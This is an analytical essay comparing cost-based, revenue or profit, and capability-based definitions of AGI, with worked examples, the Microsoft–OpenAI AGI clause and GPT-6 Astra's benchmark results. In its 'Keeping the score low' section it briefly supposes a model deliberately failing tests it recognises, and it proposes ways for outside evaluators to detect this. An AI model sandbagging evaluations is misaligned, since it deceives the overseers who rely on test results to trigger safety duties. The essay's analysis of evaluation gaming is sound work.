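Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unequally across tasks. Erol and colleagues instead measured the cost of a correct answer, counting a human expert as one way to get it. From May 2024 to February 2025, that cost halved about every 2.6 months on one set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on a harder set.

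The best models do not follow this trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship models showed almost no trend. Developers keep charging high prices for their newest models, even as last year's abilities get cheaper. If a definition applies a cost test to "the best available system", that system might therefore fail every year, even while a cheaper model passes on most of the same jobs.

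Token prices can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calculates a cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks in it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the new model used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task was about the same. On the general index, it did not save enough tokens to offset the higher price.

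About eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score on that index at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about $4 per task. Both figures leave out the cost of checking and are not divided by the success rate, so neither is the cost of an accepted result.

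### The price charged and the cost of supply

The price a customer pays for AI can be far from the developer's cost of supplying it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at a promotional price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) calculated that without the promotion, the model would cost more per task than the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. A system could therefore meet a cost condition during a promotion and fail it afterwards, even if the model stayed the same.

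Price and cost can also move in opposite directions. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 providers will spend over 90% less to run a model with a trillion parameters than they did in 2025. It does not expect them to pass all of the savings on to customers, and it notes that AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) cites another Gartner forecast, compatible with the first, that the cost of resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will rise above the cost of an offshore human agent by 2030.

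The cost of supply also depends on how the developer spreads the cost of training across tasks. If training costs $2 billion and the model does 100 million tasks, training adds $20 to each. If it does 10 billion, training adds 20 cents. The developer can honestly report either the cost of one more task or the average cost including training, and the first might be below the wage while the second is above it.

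A definition meant to predict what employers will do should use the price they pay. One meant to describe the technology should use the cost of supply, but the developer holds those figures, so the other party to a contract would need a right to audit them.

### AGI in Zurich but not in Dhaka

Wages for the same work differ widely between countries. *AlphaEval* values each of its tasks at both American and Beijing wages, and a cost-based definition of AGI would have to specify which wages to use.

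Suppose the four-hour job pays $80 an hour in Zurich and $5 an hour in Dhaka, and the AI system costs $10 per attempt in both cities. Checking each attempt takes a local worker half an hour at the local wage. In Zurich, the worker costs $320 and the AI system costs (10 + 40) / 0.5 = $100. In Dhaka, the worker costs $20 and the AI system costs (10 + 2.50) / 0.5 = $25, so the same system is AGI in Zurich but not in Dhaka.

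The gap between the two AI costs comes from checking, which is also cheaper in Dhaka. Leaving uncaught errors aside, let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the hours the job takes a person and *t* the hours of checking per attempt. AI is cheaper when (*c* + *tw*) / *r* is less than *wh*. If *rh* is greater than *t*, this is the same as

*w* > *c* / (*rh* − *t*).

In the example, the break-even wage is 10 / (2 − 0.5), or about $6.67 an hour. If checking takes two hours instead of half an hour, *rh* − *t* is zero and AI is more expensive at every wage. Higher wages favor AI only if the checking time *t* is less than *rh*.

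Remote work complicates the choice of wage, because a Zurich firm might be able to send the job to Dhaka. A definition could require AI to cost less than the cheapest qualified person the employer could hire, which is close to Gartner's comparison with offshore agents. The offshore comparison works for customer service but not for a job that legally requires a Swiss licence. The parties to a contract could name a figure with a fixed base year, such as the median US wage for the occupation in 2025 plus benefits. Governments planning help for displaced workers would do better to use local wages, since a US national figure is a poor guide to jobs in Bangladesh.

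### How parties could game it

A developer that wants a declaration of AGI could sell below cost while the test is running. Suppose an attempt costs $90 to supply, checking it costs $25 and half of all attempts succeed. An accepted result then costs $230, so the system fails against a worker who charges $200. If the developer charges only $60 per attempt, an accepted result costs $170 and the system passes. Subsidies have less effect when checking makes up most of the cost. In the slow-checking example, even free computing would only lower the cost to exactly $200.

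A business can also move the checking to its customers. An airline might replace its refund staff with a chatbot and close each case when the customer stops replying. It would record a low cost per case, but customers would spend their own time finding mistakes and phoning to correct them, and some would give up. The formula should therefore include everyone's checking time, and an unresolved complaint should not count as an accepted result.

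Choosing easy tasks makes a cost-based definition easier to meet, just as it does with labour-substitution definitions. In the example with easy and hard jobs, dropping the hard ones would cut the average cost from $194 to $39.

A developer that wants to avoid an AGI declaration could raise its prices or choose a wasteful set-up. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, for example, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest effort setting but 17.5% for $38,166 at a low one. A contract could guard against this by requiring the cheapest set-up that reaches the agreed quality. It could also use the average price over a full year to guard against temporary discounts.

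### Today's cost or next year's?

New AI abilities are often very expensive at first. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in a high-compute configuration that used 172 times as much compute as its more economical one. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost of such a score at roughly $4,500 per task. That was too expensive to affect the labour market that month, but dismissing the result because of its cost would have left a reader with little warning of what came next.

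One response is to set the threshold by the cost expected in a year, but forecasts vary too much to settle a dispute. Suppose each attempt uses $175 of computing and $25 of checking and succeeds half the time, so an accepted result costs $400, compared with $200 for a worker. If computing costs halve every 1.10 years, as Du found for the cheapest models, an accepted result will cost about $236 in a year, still more than the worker. If they halve every 7.1 months, it will cost about $158, and AI will meet the threshold. If a single release cuts computing costs by 85%, as GPT-6.2 Sol roughly did for Astra's level of performance, AI will meet it within weeks.

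Today's cost is the better choice for a licence that ends when AGI arrives, because either party could hire an expert to produce a favourable forecast of future costs. Support for displaced workers takes time to organise, so a government has good reason to act on expected costs and accept some false alarms. It could also get early warning without a forecast by setting the threshold at, for example, ten times the human cost. At the two halving rates above, computing costs take between two and nearly four years to fall tenfold, though the total cost of the task would fall more slowly if people still had to check the work.

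## Defining AGI by revenue or profit

A revenue or profit definition sets the threshold for AGI as a sum of money. Unlike a cost-based definition, it doesn't require finding out what a worker would charge for the same job, and it needs no task lists or graders. The best-known example is "sufficient AGI", a test that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added to their agreement in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

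### Where the $100 billion came from

The companies kept the terms private, so the first accounts of the test came from leaks. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the Information. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

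There was a maximum because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. It became a "capped-profit" company in 2019. The premise, according to Fortune (2023), was that a company that built AGI would be by far the most valuable on the planet. The first backers could receive up to 100 times their investment, and any profit above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Fortune (2019). Later investors, including Microsoft, had different caps.

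The $100 billion was therefore the most that OpenAI might have to pay these investors, not an estimate of what AGI would earn. If they had invested twice as much on the same terms, the threshold would have doubled, and a system that met the original threshold might have fallen short of the new one. The sum is small compared with some estimates of what AGI would be worth. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions, that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. The threshold is about 0.3% of that.

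According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, OpenAI's board had to determine that its AI was capable of generating the $100 billion in profits, not that it had already done so, and Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding this. Microsoft reportedly could not refuse unreasonably, so a judge might have had to rule on whether its doubts about a forecast were reasonable. When the $100 billion figure leaked, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, have met the test while still losing money.

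The reports differ on whether profit was enough by itself. According to the first, the system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the money. According to the later one, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once the board made its determination about profit. If the later report is right, a very profitable chatbot could have ended those rights without being able to do most human work.

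### The $92 billion target

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft produced more exact figures. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo to the company's board that a total investment of $13 billion would return $92 billion, or about seven times as much, GeekWire reported from the court. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the target would also rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. An expert witness for Musk said that OpenAI would need $275 billion to pay all its investors their target returns. The nonprofit's share of this was $6.08 billion.

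Suppose that OpenAI had a system that everyone expected to earn $150 billion in total.

| Possible threshold | Sum | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's target in 2023 | $92 billion | Yes |
| The reported maximum for the earliest investors | About $100 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft's target after four yearly increases, before inflation | $191 billion | No |
| The targets of all investors | $275 billion | No |

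If the AGI test followed Microsoft's target, OpenAI's forecasts would have needed to grow by more than a fifth each year for the company to get closer to passing.

The $92 billion is good evidence of the return Microsoft wanted for its risk. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. The figure is much weaker evidence about AI, and even Microsoft's progress towards the target depends on what counts as a return. A Microsoft employee put the company's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion (Quartz, 2026), about a tenth of the target. But OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion in October 2025, well above the target, even though it had yet to make an annual profit. The restructuring that month removed the caps, and the companies dropped the AGI clause the following April.

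### Suleyman's million dollars

Suleyman's test applies to a single AI agent rather than a company. The agent gets $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling products online. It would have to research the market, design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the advertising. A person would step in only for tasks like opening a bank account. Suleyman proposed this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI.

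An agent that succeeded repeatedly would show that it could plan over months, recover from mistakes and deal with people who wanted its money, which exam questions don't test well. A single success would show much less, because it could be luck. If a developer ran ten agents that each made a fair bet paying ten times the stake, each would have a one in ten chance of winning, and there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed the test. The developer could publicise that success and not report the failures. A sound version of the test would count every attempt and exclude gambling and fraud.

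The test also becomes harder as the technology spreads. If a million people each ran a copy of the same agent, the copies would have to make $900 billion in total for all of them to pass. Most would fail because they were competing with each other, even if each was as capable as the first.

### A share price that rises tenfold

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to profits above the caps. It received 26% of the new company and a warrant, which is a conditional right to additional shares. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the foundation gets these shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation would get.

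The warrant does not mention AGI, but it partly replaced a promise that the profits from AGI would go to the public. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to $5 trillion. The company could reach that value without building AGI, since a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of only 16.6% a year. Microsoft's share price rose more than tenfold between the end of 2009 and the end of 2024, and Microsoft had not built AGI.

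A share price is evidence of what investors expect a company to earn. It can change years before a breakthrough affects the company's accounts, but it also changes with interest rates, rumours and investors' mood.

Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, worries that the warrant rewards speed when caution might be better for the public. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. Suppose the shares stand at 9.8 times their starting value with a month to go, and the committee has doubts about a model that investors are eager to see. If it halts the release, the foundation could lose the entire warrant.

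### The case for money as a test

Revenue and profit are appealing tests of AGI for three reasons, each partly true: auditors can check them, companies cannot fake them for long, and courts understand them.

Auditors can check what a company earned last year, but not what a system could earn. They also audit companies rather than models. OpenAI's subscription revenue depends on several models, a well-known brand, an app and a sales team, and no accounting rule determines how much of it came from any one model.

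Profit is harder to fake when it is measured over a longer period. If a company delays $1 billion of spending from December to January, this year's profit rises by $1 billion and next year's falls by the same amount, so the two-year total is unchanged. A threshold for average profit over five years would therefore be fairly hard to manipulate, but the parties would have to wait five years to learn whether it had been met. The sufficient-AGI test avoided that wait by accepting evidence of future profit, which removed the protection that a long measurement period provides.

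Courts regularly rule on past earnings, as in the earnout disputes, but they are warier of forecasts. American courts generally award lost future profits only if the claimant can prove them with reasonable certainty, which is difficult for a business with no record of profit. A judge in a dispute over sufficient AGI might have had to assess a forecast of $100 billion in profit from a company that had never made an annual profit.

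The argument also assumes that more capable AI earns more, which is quite plausible for revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Sales probably could not have grown twelvefold in a year unless customers found the AI much more useful.

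Profit can fall while revenue grows. The same Fortune article reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after an operating profit in the previous quarter, even though its revenue grew by about 47%. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A test based on quarterly operating profit would have counted Anthropic as closer to AGI in the spring than in the summer. Fortune also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares, and such charges can grow because a company's shares have become more valuable.

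Competition can weaken the link between profit and capability even further. Suppose an AI system does 2 billion tasks a year at a cost of $10 each, and customers would pay up to $100 per task. A developer with no rivals might charge $80 and make a profit of $140 billion a year. If two other developers release equally good systems and the price falls to $12, the three together make $4 billion on the same number of tasks. There are now three such systems instead of one, but no developer comes near a $100 billion annual profit threshold. Low profit is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks ability.

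### How parties could game it

OpenAI had a reason to declare sufficient AGI early, because this would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Under a test based on future profit, the two companies would have disputed the forecast. Suppose OpenAI expected a profit of $4 billion next year. If profit then grew by 20% a year, the total over ten years would be $104 billion, enough to pass. If it grew by 15%, the total would be $81 billion, too little to pass, and nobody can reliably predict which of the two rates will hold over ten years.

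A developer can also influence the result by timing its spending. OpenAI warned investors in 2018 that it might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash in research, according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. Suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, spends $25 billion on running its models and $45 billion on research, and so loses $10 billion. It could argue that it has the *ability* to make $35 billion a year by stopping the research, and would pass $100 billion in total within three years. The other side could answer that rivals would overtake it long before then. A contract that defines AGI by what a system could earn should therefore state how much research spending to assume.

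Contract terms can change a company's profit by billions of dollars without any change in its models. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that OpenAI planned to share a smaller percentage of its revenue. The expected gain of $50 billion was half the reported AGI threshold.

A revenue threshold avoids disputes about spending but depends on how a company books its sales. Suppose customers pay $12 billion for a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $12 billion if it books the sales gross, with the cloud company's $2.4 billion as an expense, and $9.6 billion if it books them net. Its profit is the same either way, but it passes a $10 billion revenue threshold only if it books gross. Under accounting rules, the choice depends on which company controls the service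 before the customer receives it, and the two companies can influence that when they write their contract.

Linked companies can also create revenue by trading with each other. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on the investor's computers, the cloud company records $5 billion of AI revenue even though no outside customer has paid for AI. Group accounts cancel out sales between a parent and the companies it controls, but this usually doesn't apply to minority stakes. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Corden (2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that found around 70% of its AI revenue depends entirely on OpenAI. These sales are real, because OpenAI uses the computing it buys. But a test of how much the world pays for AI should count the money from OpenAI's customers only once, not again when OpenAI passes it on to Microsoft.

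### Ordinary products that pass

Alphabet, which owns Google, is a close real-life counterpart to the imaginary advertising program that passes a profit test but fails the other three kinds. It made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and most of its revenue came from advertising. If the threshold is a running total with no deadline, a much smaller product that earns $5 billion a year would qualify as AGI after twenty years.

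The parties could guard against this by limiting how much any one industry can contribute. If the threshold were $100 billion and at most $10 billion could come from each industry, an advertising program could reach no more than a tenth of the threshold. They could also exclude sales to linked companies and count only work that the AI does without human help. But they would then have to define the industries and judge how much of the work the AI had done, and a labour-substitution definition has many of the same difficulties.

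A revenue or profit threshold works better when its consequence is also financial. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extremely large profits with the public, could work without anyone establishing whether the profits came from AGI. Some safety laws similarly use revenue to spare small companies the cost of complying, which requires only that revenue be a fair guide to what a company can afford.

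## Defining AGI by abilities and test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected profit as a test of AGI because narrow products can pass it. Like Google DeepMind and ARC Prize, they define AGI by what a system can do. These definitions don't depend on market performance, but someone still has to choose the tests, decide which people to compare the system with, and combine the results to judge whether it is AGI.

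### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
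|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

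To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need a body. Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. A contract would need to state the share, because a system that beat the median skilled adult at 80% of tasks would be a Competent AGI if the threshold were 75% but not if it were 90%.

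"Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, but matches the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher. On that reading, a system could outperform half of all skilled people at almost everything and still fall well short of the Charter's definition.

A separate scale covers autonomy, from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the AI acts on its own. It describes how people use a system, and they may choose a low level even for a very capable system. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems" combines ability and use. A developer that wanted to avoid declaring AGI could make its system require approval at every step and argue that it was not autonomous. On Morris and colleagues' scales, this would lower the system's autonomy level but not its AGI level.

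The generality scale is cruder because it has only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five levels instead, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

### A profile instead of a level

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties that people use in intelligent behaviour. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

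Testers would give the system and a large sample of people the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, then work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not add up the ten results. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, but that a system lagging behind people on even one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence.

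Their human sample is a cross-section of adults who finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues use people who have the skill being tested. This makes a large difference for specialist knowledge. About one American adult in 200 is a lawyer, so an AI system that knew more law than every non-lawyer but less than every lawyer would rank at about the 99.5th percentile of adults and at the bottom among lawyers.

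Nobody can yet apply the framework in full. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have been trained on them.

### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores in ten domains to get a total out of 100, and they define AGI as a score of 100. Each domain is worth ten points. They take the domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests.

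| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

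Many of the tasks are easy for people. For example, a user might test memory storage by asking the system to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 scored zero in that domain but got full marks in mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. They let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two honest graders could reach different totals, and a contract using this score would have to name the tests and the grader.

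### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who worked on both Google frameworks, uses a lower threshold that he calls minimal AGI. A minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed two-stage test. The system must first succeed at a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's details then spend months looking for weak points, and the system passes only if they find none.

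Developers would find the second stage hard to prepare for, because they would not know the tasks in advance. But the rule needs to define a weak point. Even a system that gets 99.9% of ordinary tasks right would fail about 20 times if the teams tried 20,000 of them, and most people would fail more often. A fairer rule would count a kind of task as a weak point only if most adults do it reliably and the system usually gets it wrong.

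Legg has also described AGI as performing better than a typical human on "virtually all" such tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that this changes the definition he and Legg had discussed publicly a year earlier.

### Learning as the measure

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knows. If one person reaches a given level of Spanish after 200 hours and another after 2,000, the first seems to be the better learner, unless she already spoke a similar language such as Portuguese.

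The first two ARC-AGI tests are puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions, so the player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize compares the number of moves an AI system makes with the median for people who completed the level.

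ARC Prize uses these tests to look for a remaining gap between AI and AGI. A low score shows that there is a gap, but a system with a high score may still have weaknesses that the games do not test. A contract could therefore use ARC-AGI as one condition for AGI but should not use it as the only one.

### Nine high scores and one low one

The rule for combining scores can matter more than the scores. Imagine a system that scores 95% in nine areas and 10% in the tenth. Its average is

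(9 × 95 + 10) / 10 = 86.5%,

but its lowest score is 10%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is about 76%. This punishes a very low score more than the ordinary average does, and a single zero brings it down to zero.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average to combine the domains, and proposes another method. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5 would score zero because it scores zero in at least one domain. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to equal weights, since a system that cannot remember anything new still earns points for speed.

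The complaint is weaker against the definition of AGI than against the percentage. A system can average 100% only if it scores 100% in every domain, so at that threshold it makes no difference whether the test uses the average or the lowest score. At a lower threshold, it can. If a contract put AGI at 85%, the imaginary system would pass on its average despite failing almost completely in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

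The main definitions treat the imaginary system differently. For the two Google frameworks, its scores are taken as percentiles within the human comparison group.

| Definition | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Reach the level on most tasks | Expert AGI, if nine areas out of ten are enough |
| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework | Report ten results without a total | Does not match human generality |
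| Hendrycks and colleagues | Average, with AGI at 100% | 86.5% of the way to AGI |
| Minimal AGI | Pass typical tasks, then survive a search for weak points | Not AGI, if the weak area includes typical tasks |
| ARC-AGI | Test one broad ability, learning in unfamiliar settings | None |

### Astra's near-perfect scores

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model had saturated several tests at once.

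| Test | Earlier result | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best entry in the 2025 competition) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, earlier in 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor) | 97.6% |

The jump on ARC-AGI-2 looks bigger than it was because competition entrants had far less computing power. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose enormously, however the results are interpreted. R&D World reported that Opus 4.6 had led the ranking with half a percent, while models from OpenAI, Google and xAI scored close to zero.

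Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. OpenAI's launch page put the higher score next to 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Better harnesses therefore seem to account for much of the final rise to 100%, although the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came with a new model on the same harness.

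ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test measures one specific part of intelligence. He was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Searching for such failures is close to the second stage of Legg's test. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a more basic objection, that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra against.

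Other results on OpenAI's launch page were much further from the maximum. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These results show how much a reader's impression depends on the choice of tests. They don't prove that Astra falls short of people, because OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra scored 61.2, hardly more than Sol's 60.9.

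### Raising the score

The simplest way to game a test is to train on it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes train on questions very similar or identical to the test's. Contamination can also happen by accident, when questions and answers end up on web pages that a developer collects for training. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model has seen the answers to 60 of them and can solve half of the rest. It will get 130 right and score 65%, although its real ability is 50%. Rewording the questions, or writing new ones of the same kind, should expose the difference.

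OpenAI tried the second method. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the old flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not fully explain the lower scores. Astra certainly had the ability, since it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test.

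A developer can also run a test repeatedly and publish the best result. If a model's true score is 88% and random variation has a standard deviation of three points, a single run has about a 25% chance of exceeding 90%, and ten runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one score above 90%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves.

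Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures on the Astra page after publishing it, according to TNW. Astra's listed rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1's listed FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Not every change favoured OpenAI. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered an innocent explanation: scores often change in the last hours before a launch because engineers are still settling the model, the harness and the grading. He suggested that companies should disclose what they changed. A contract should go further and fix the number of runs and the harness before testing starts.

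Keeping test questions private helps, and Artificial Analysis added more private questions to its index the day after its Astra results. These questions can still be exposed, because a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive them there. Outside evaluators therefore need new questions for each important test and the developer's promise not to keep the old ones.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more drastic way to keep the answer out of the training data. His "Einstein Test" would check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). A pass would be astonishing, but a failure would be little evidence about human-level ability, since almost every human would fail too. The test would also apply to a specially trained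 model rather than to the one on sale.

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues leaves less room than most others for choosing the domains after seeing the scores. Psychologists fixed the list before the argument about AI began, so a company could not quietly drop memory storage. But Aguilera Briones notes that the choices about how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains and certify a result are newer and still open to influence.

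### Keeping the score low

A developer has the opposite motive if a high score would bring safety duties or end a profitable licence. As with a cost-based definition, it could test the model with a poor set-up and report the result truthfully. It could also train the model to fail particular questions. In principle, a model might fail questions deliberately without its developer's knowledge, if it recognised a test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

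A safety trigger should use the best score that outside evaluators can get with the developer's own tools and a generous budget. Evaluators should also be able to train the model a little further on the task, because this can bring out a hidden ability. It would be suspicious if the model failed easy questions but solved harder ones of the same kind.

### The model or the whole system?

A definition of AGI also has to specify which tools count as part of the AI. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in its coding product, Codex, that lets the model keep notes during long tasks and search earlier parts of its work. If Astra used such notes to recall an instruction from last week, whether it had long-term memory would depend on whether the definition counted the notes as part of the AI.

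Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use it that way and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this has odd results, since a person does not become more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and a system that searches the web for a historical date has not remembered it.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical. They call external search and very long inputs "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover for a weakness and tend to fail when a job needs weeks of accumulated context. But their example tasks, such as recalling the grocery list, test only the answer. A grader might therefore give Astra's notes full marks or none, depending on whether they followed the examples or the discussion.

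For most contracts, the whole system is the better choice because it is what the parties buy, sell or worry about. If the notes stop working after a month, a test that lasts longer than that will detect the failure.

### Before release and without a market

Capability definitions can be tested much sooner than economic ones. ARC Prize published its Astra results on launch day, while a profit test might take years. Morris and colleagues would accept a demonstration of what a system can do, without requiring its deployment. They would also include dangerous abilities in an AGI test if the testers kept the system isolated. OpenAI similarly tested Astra's hacking abilities before release, and launched a version that refuses the more advanced attacks.

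A fixed test also avoids the problem of changing prices, since Astra's score on FrontierMath does not depend on what mathematicians earn or what rival models cost.

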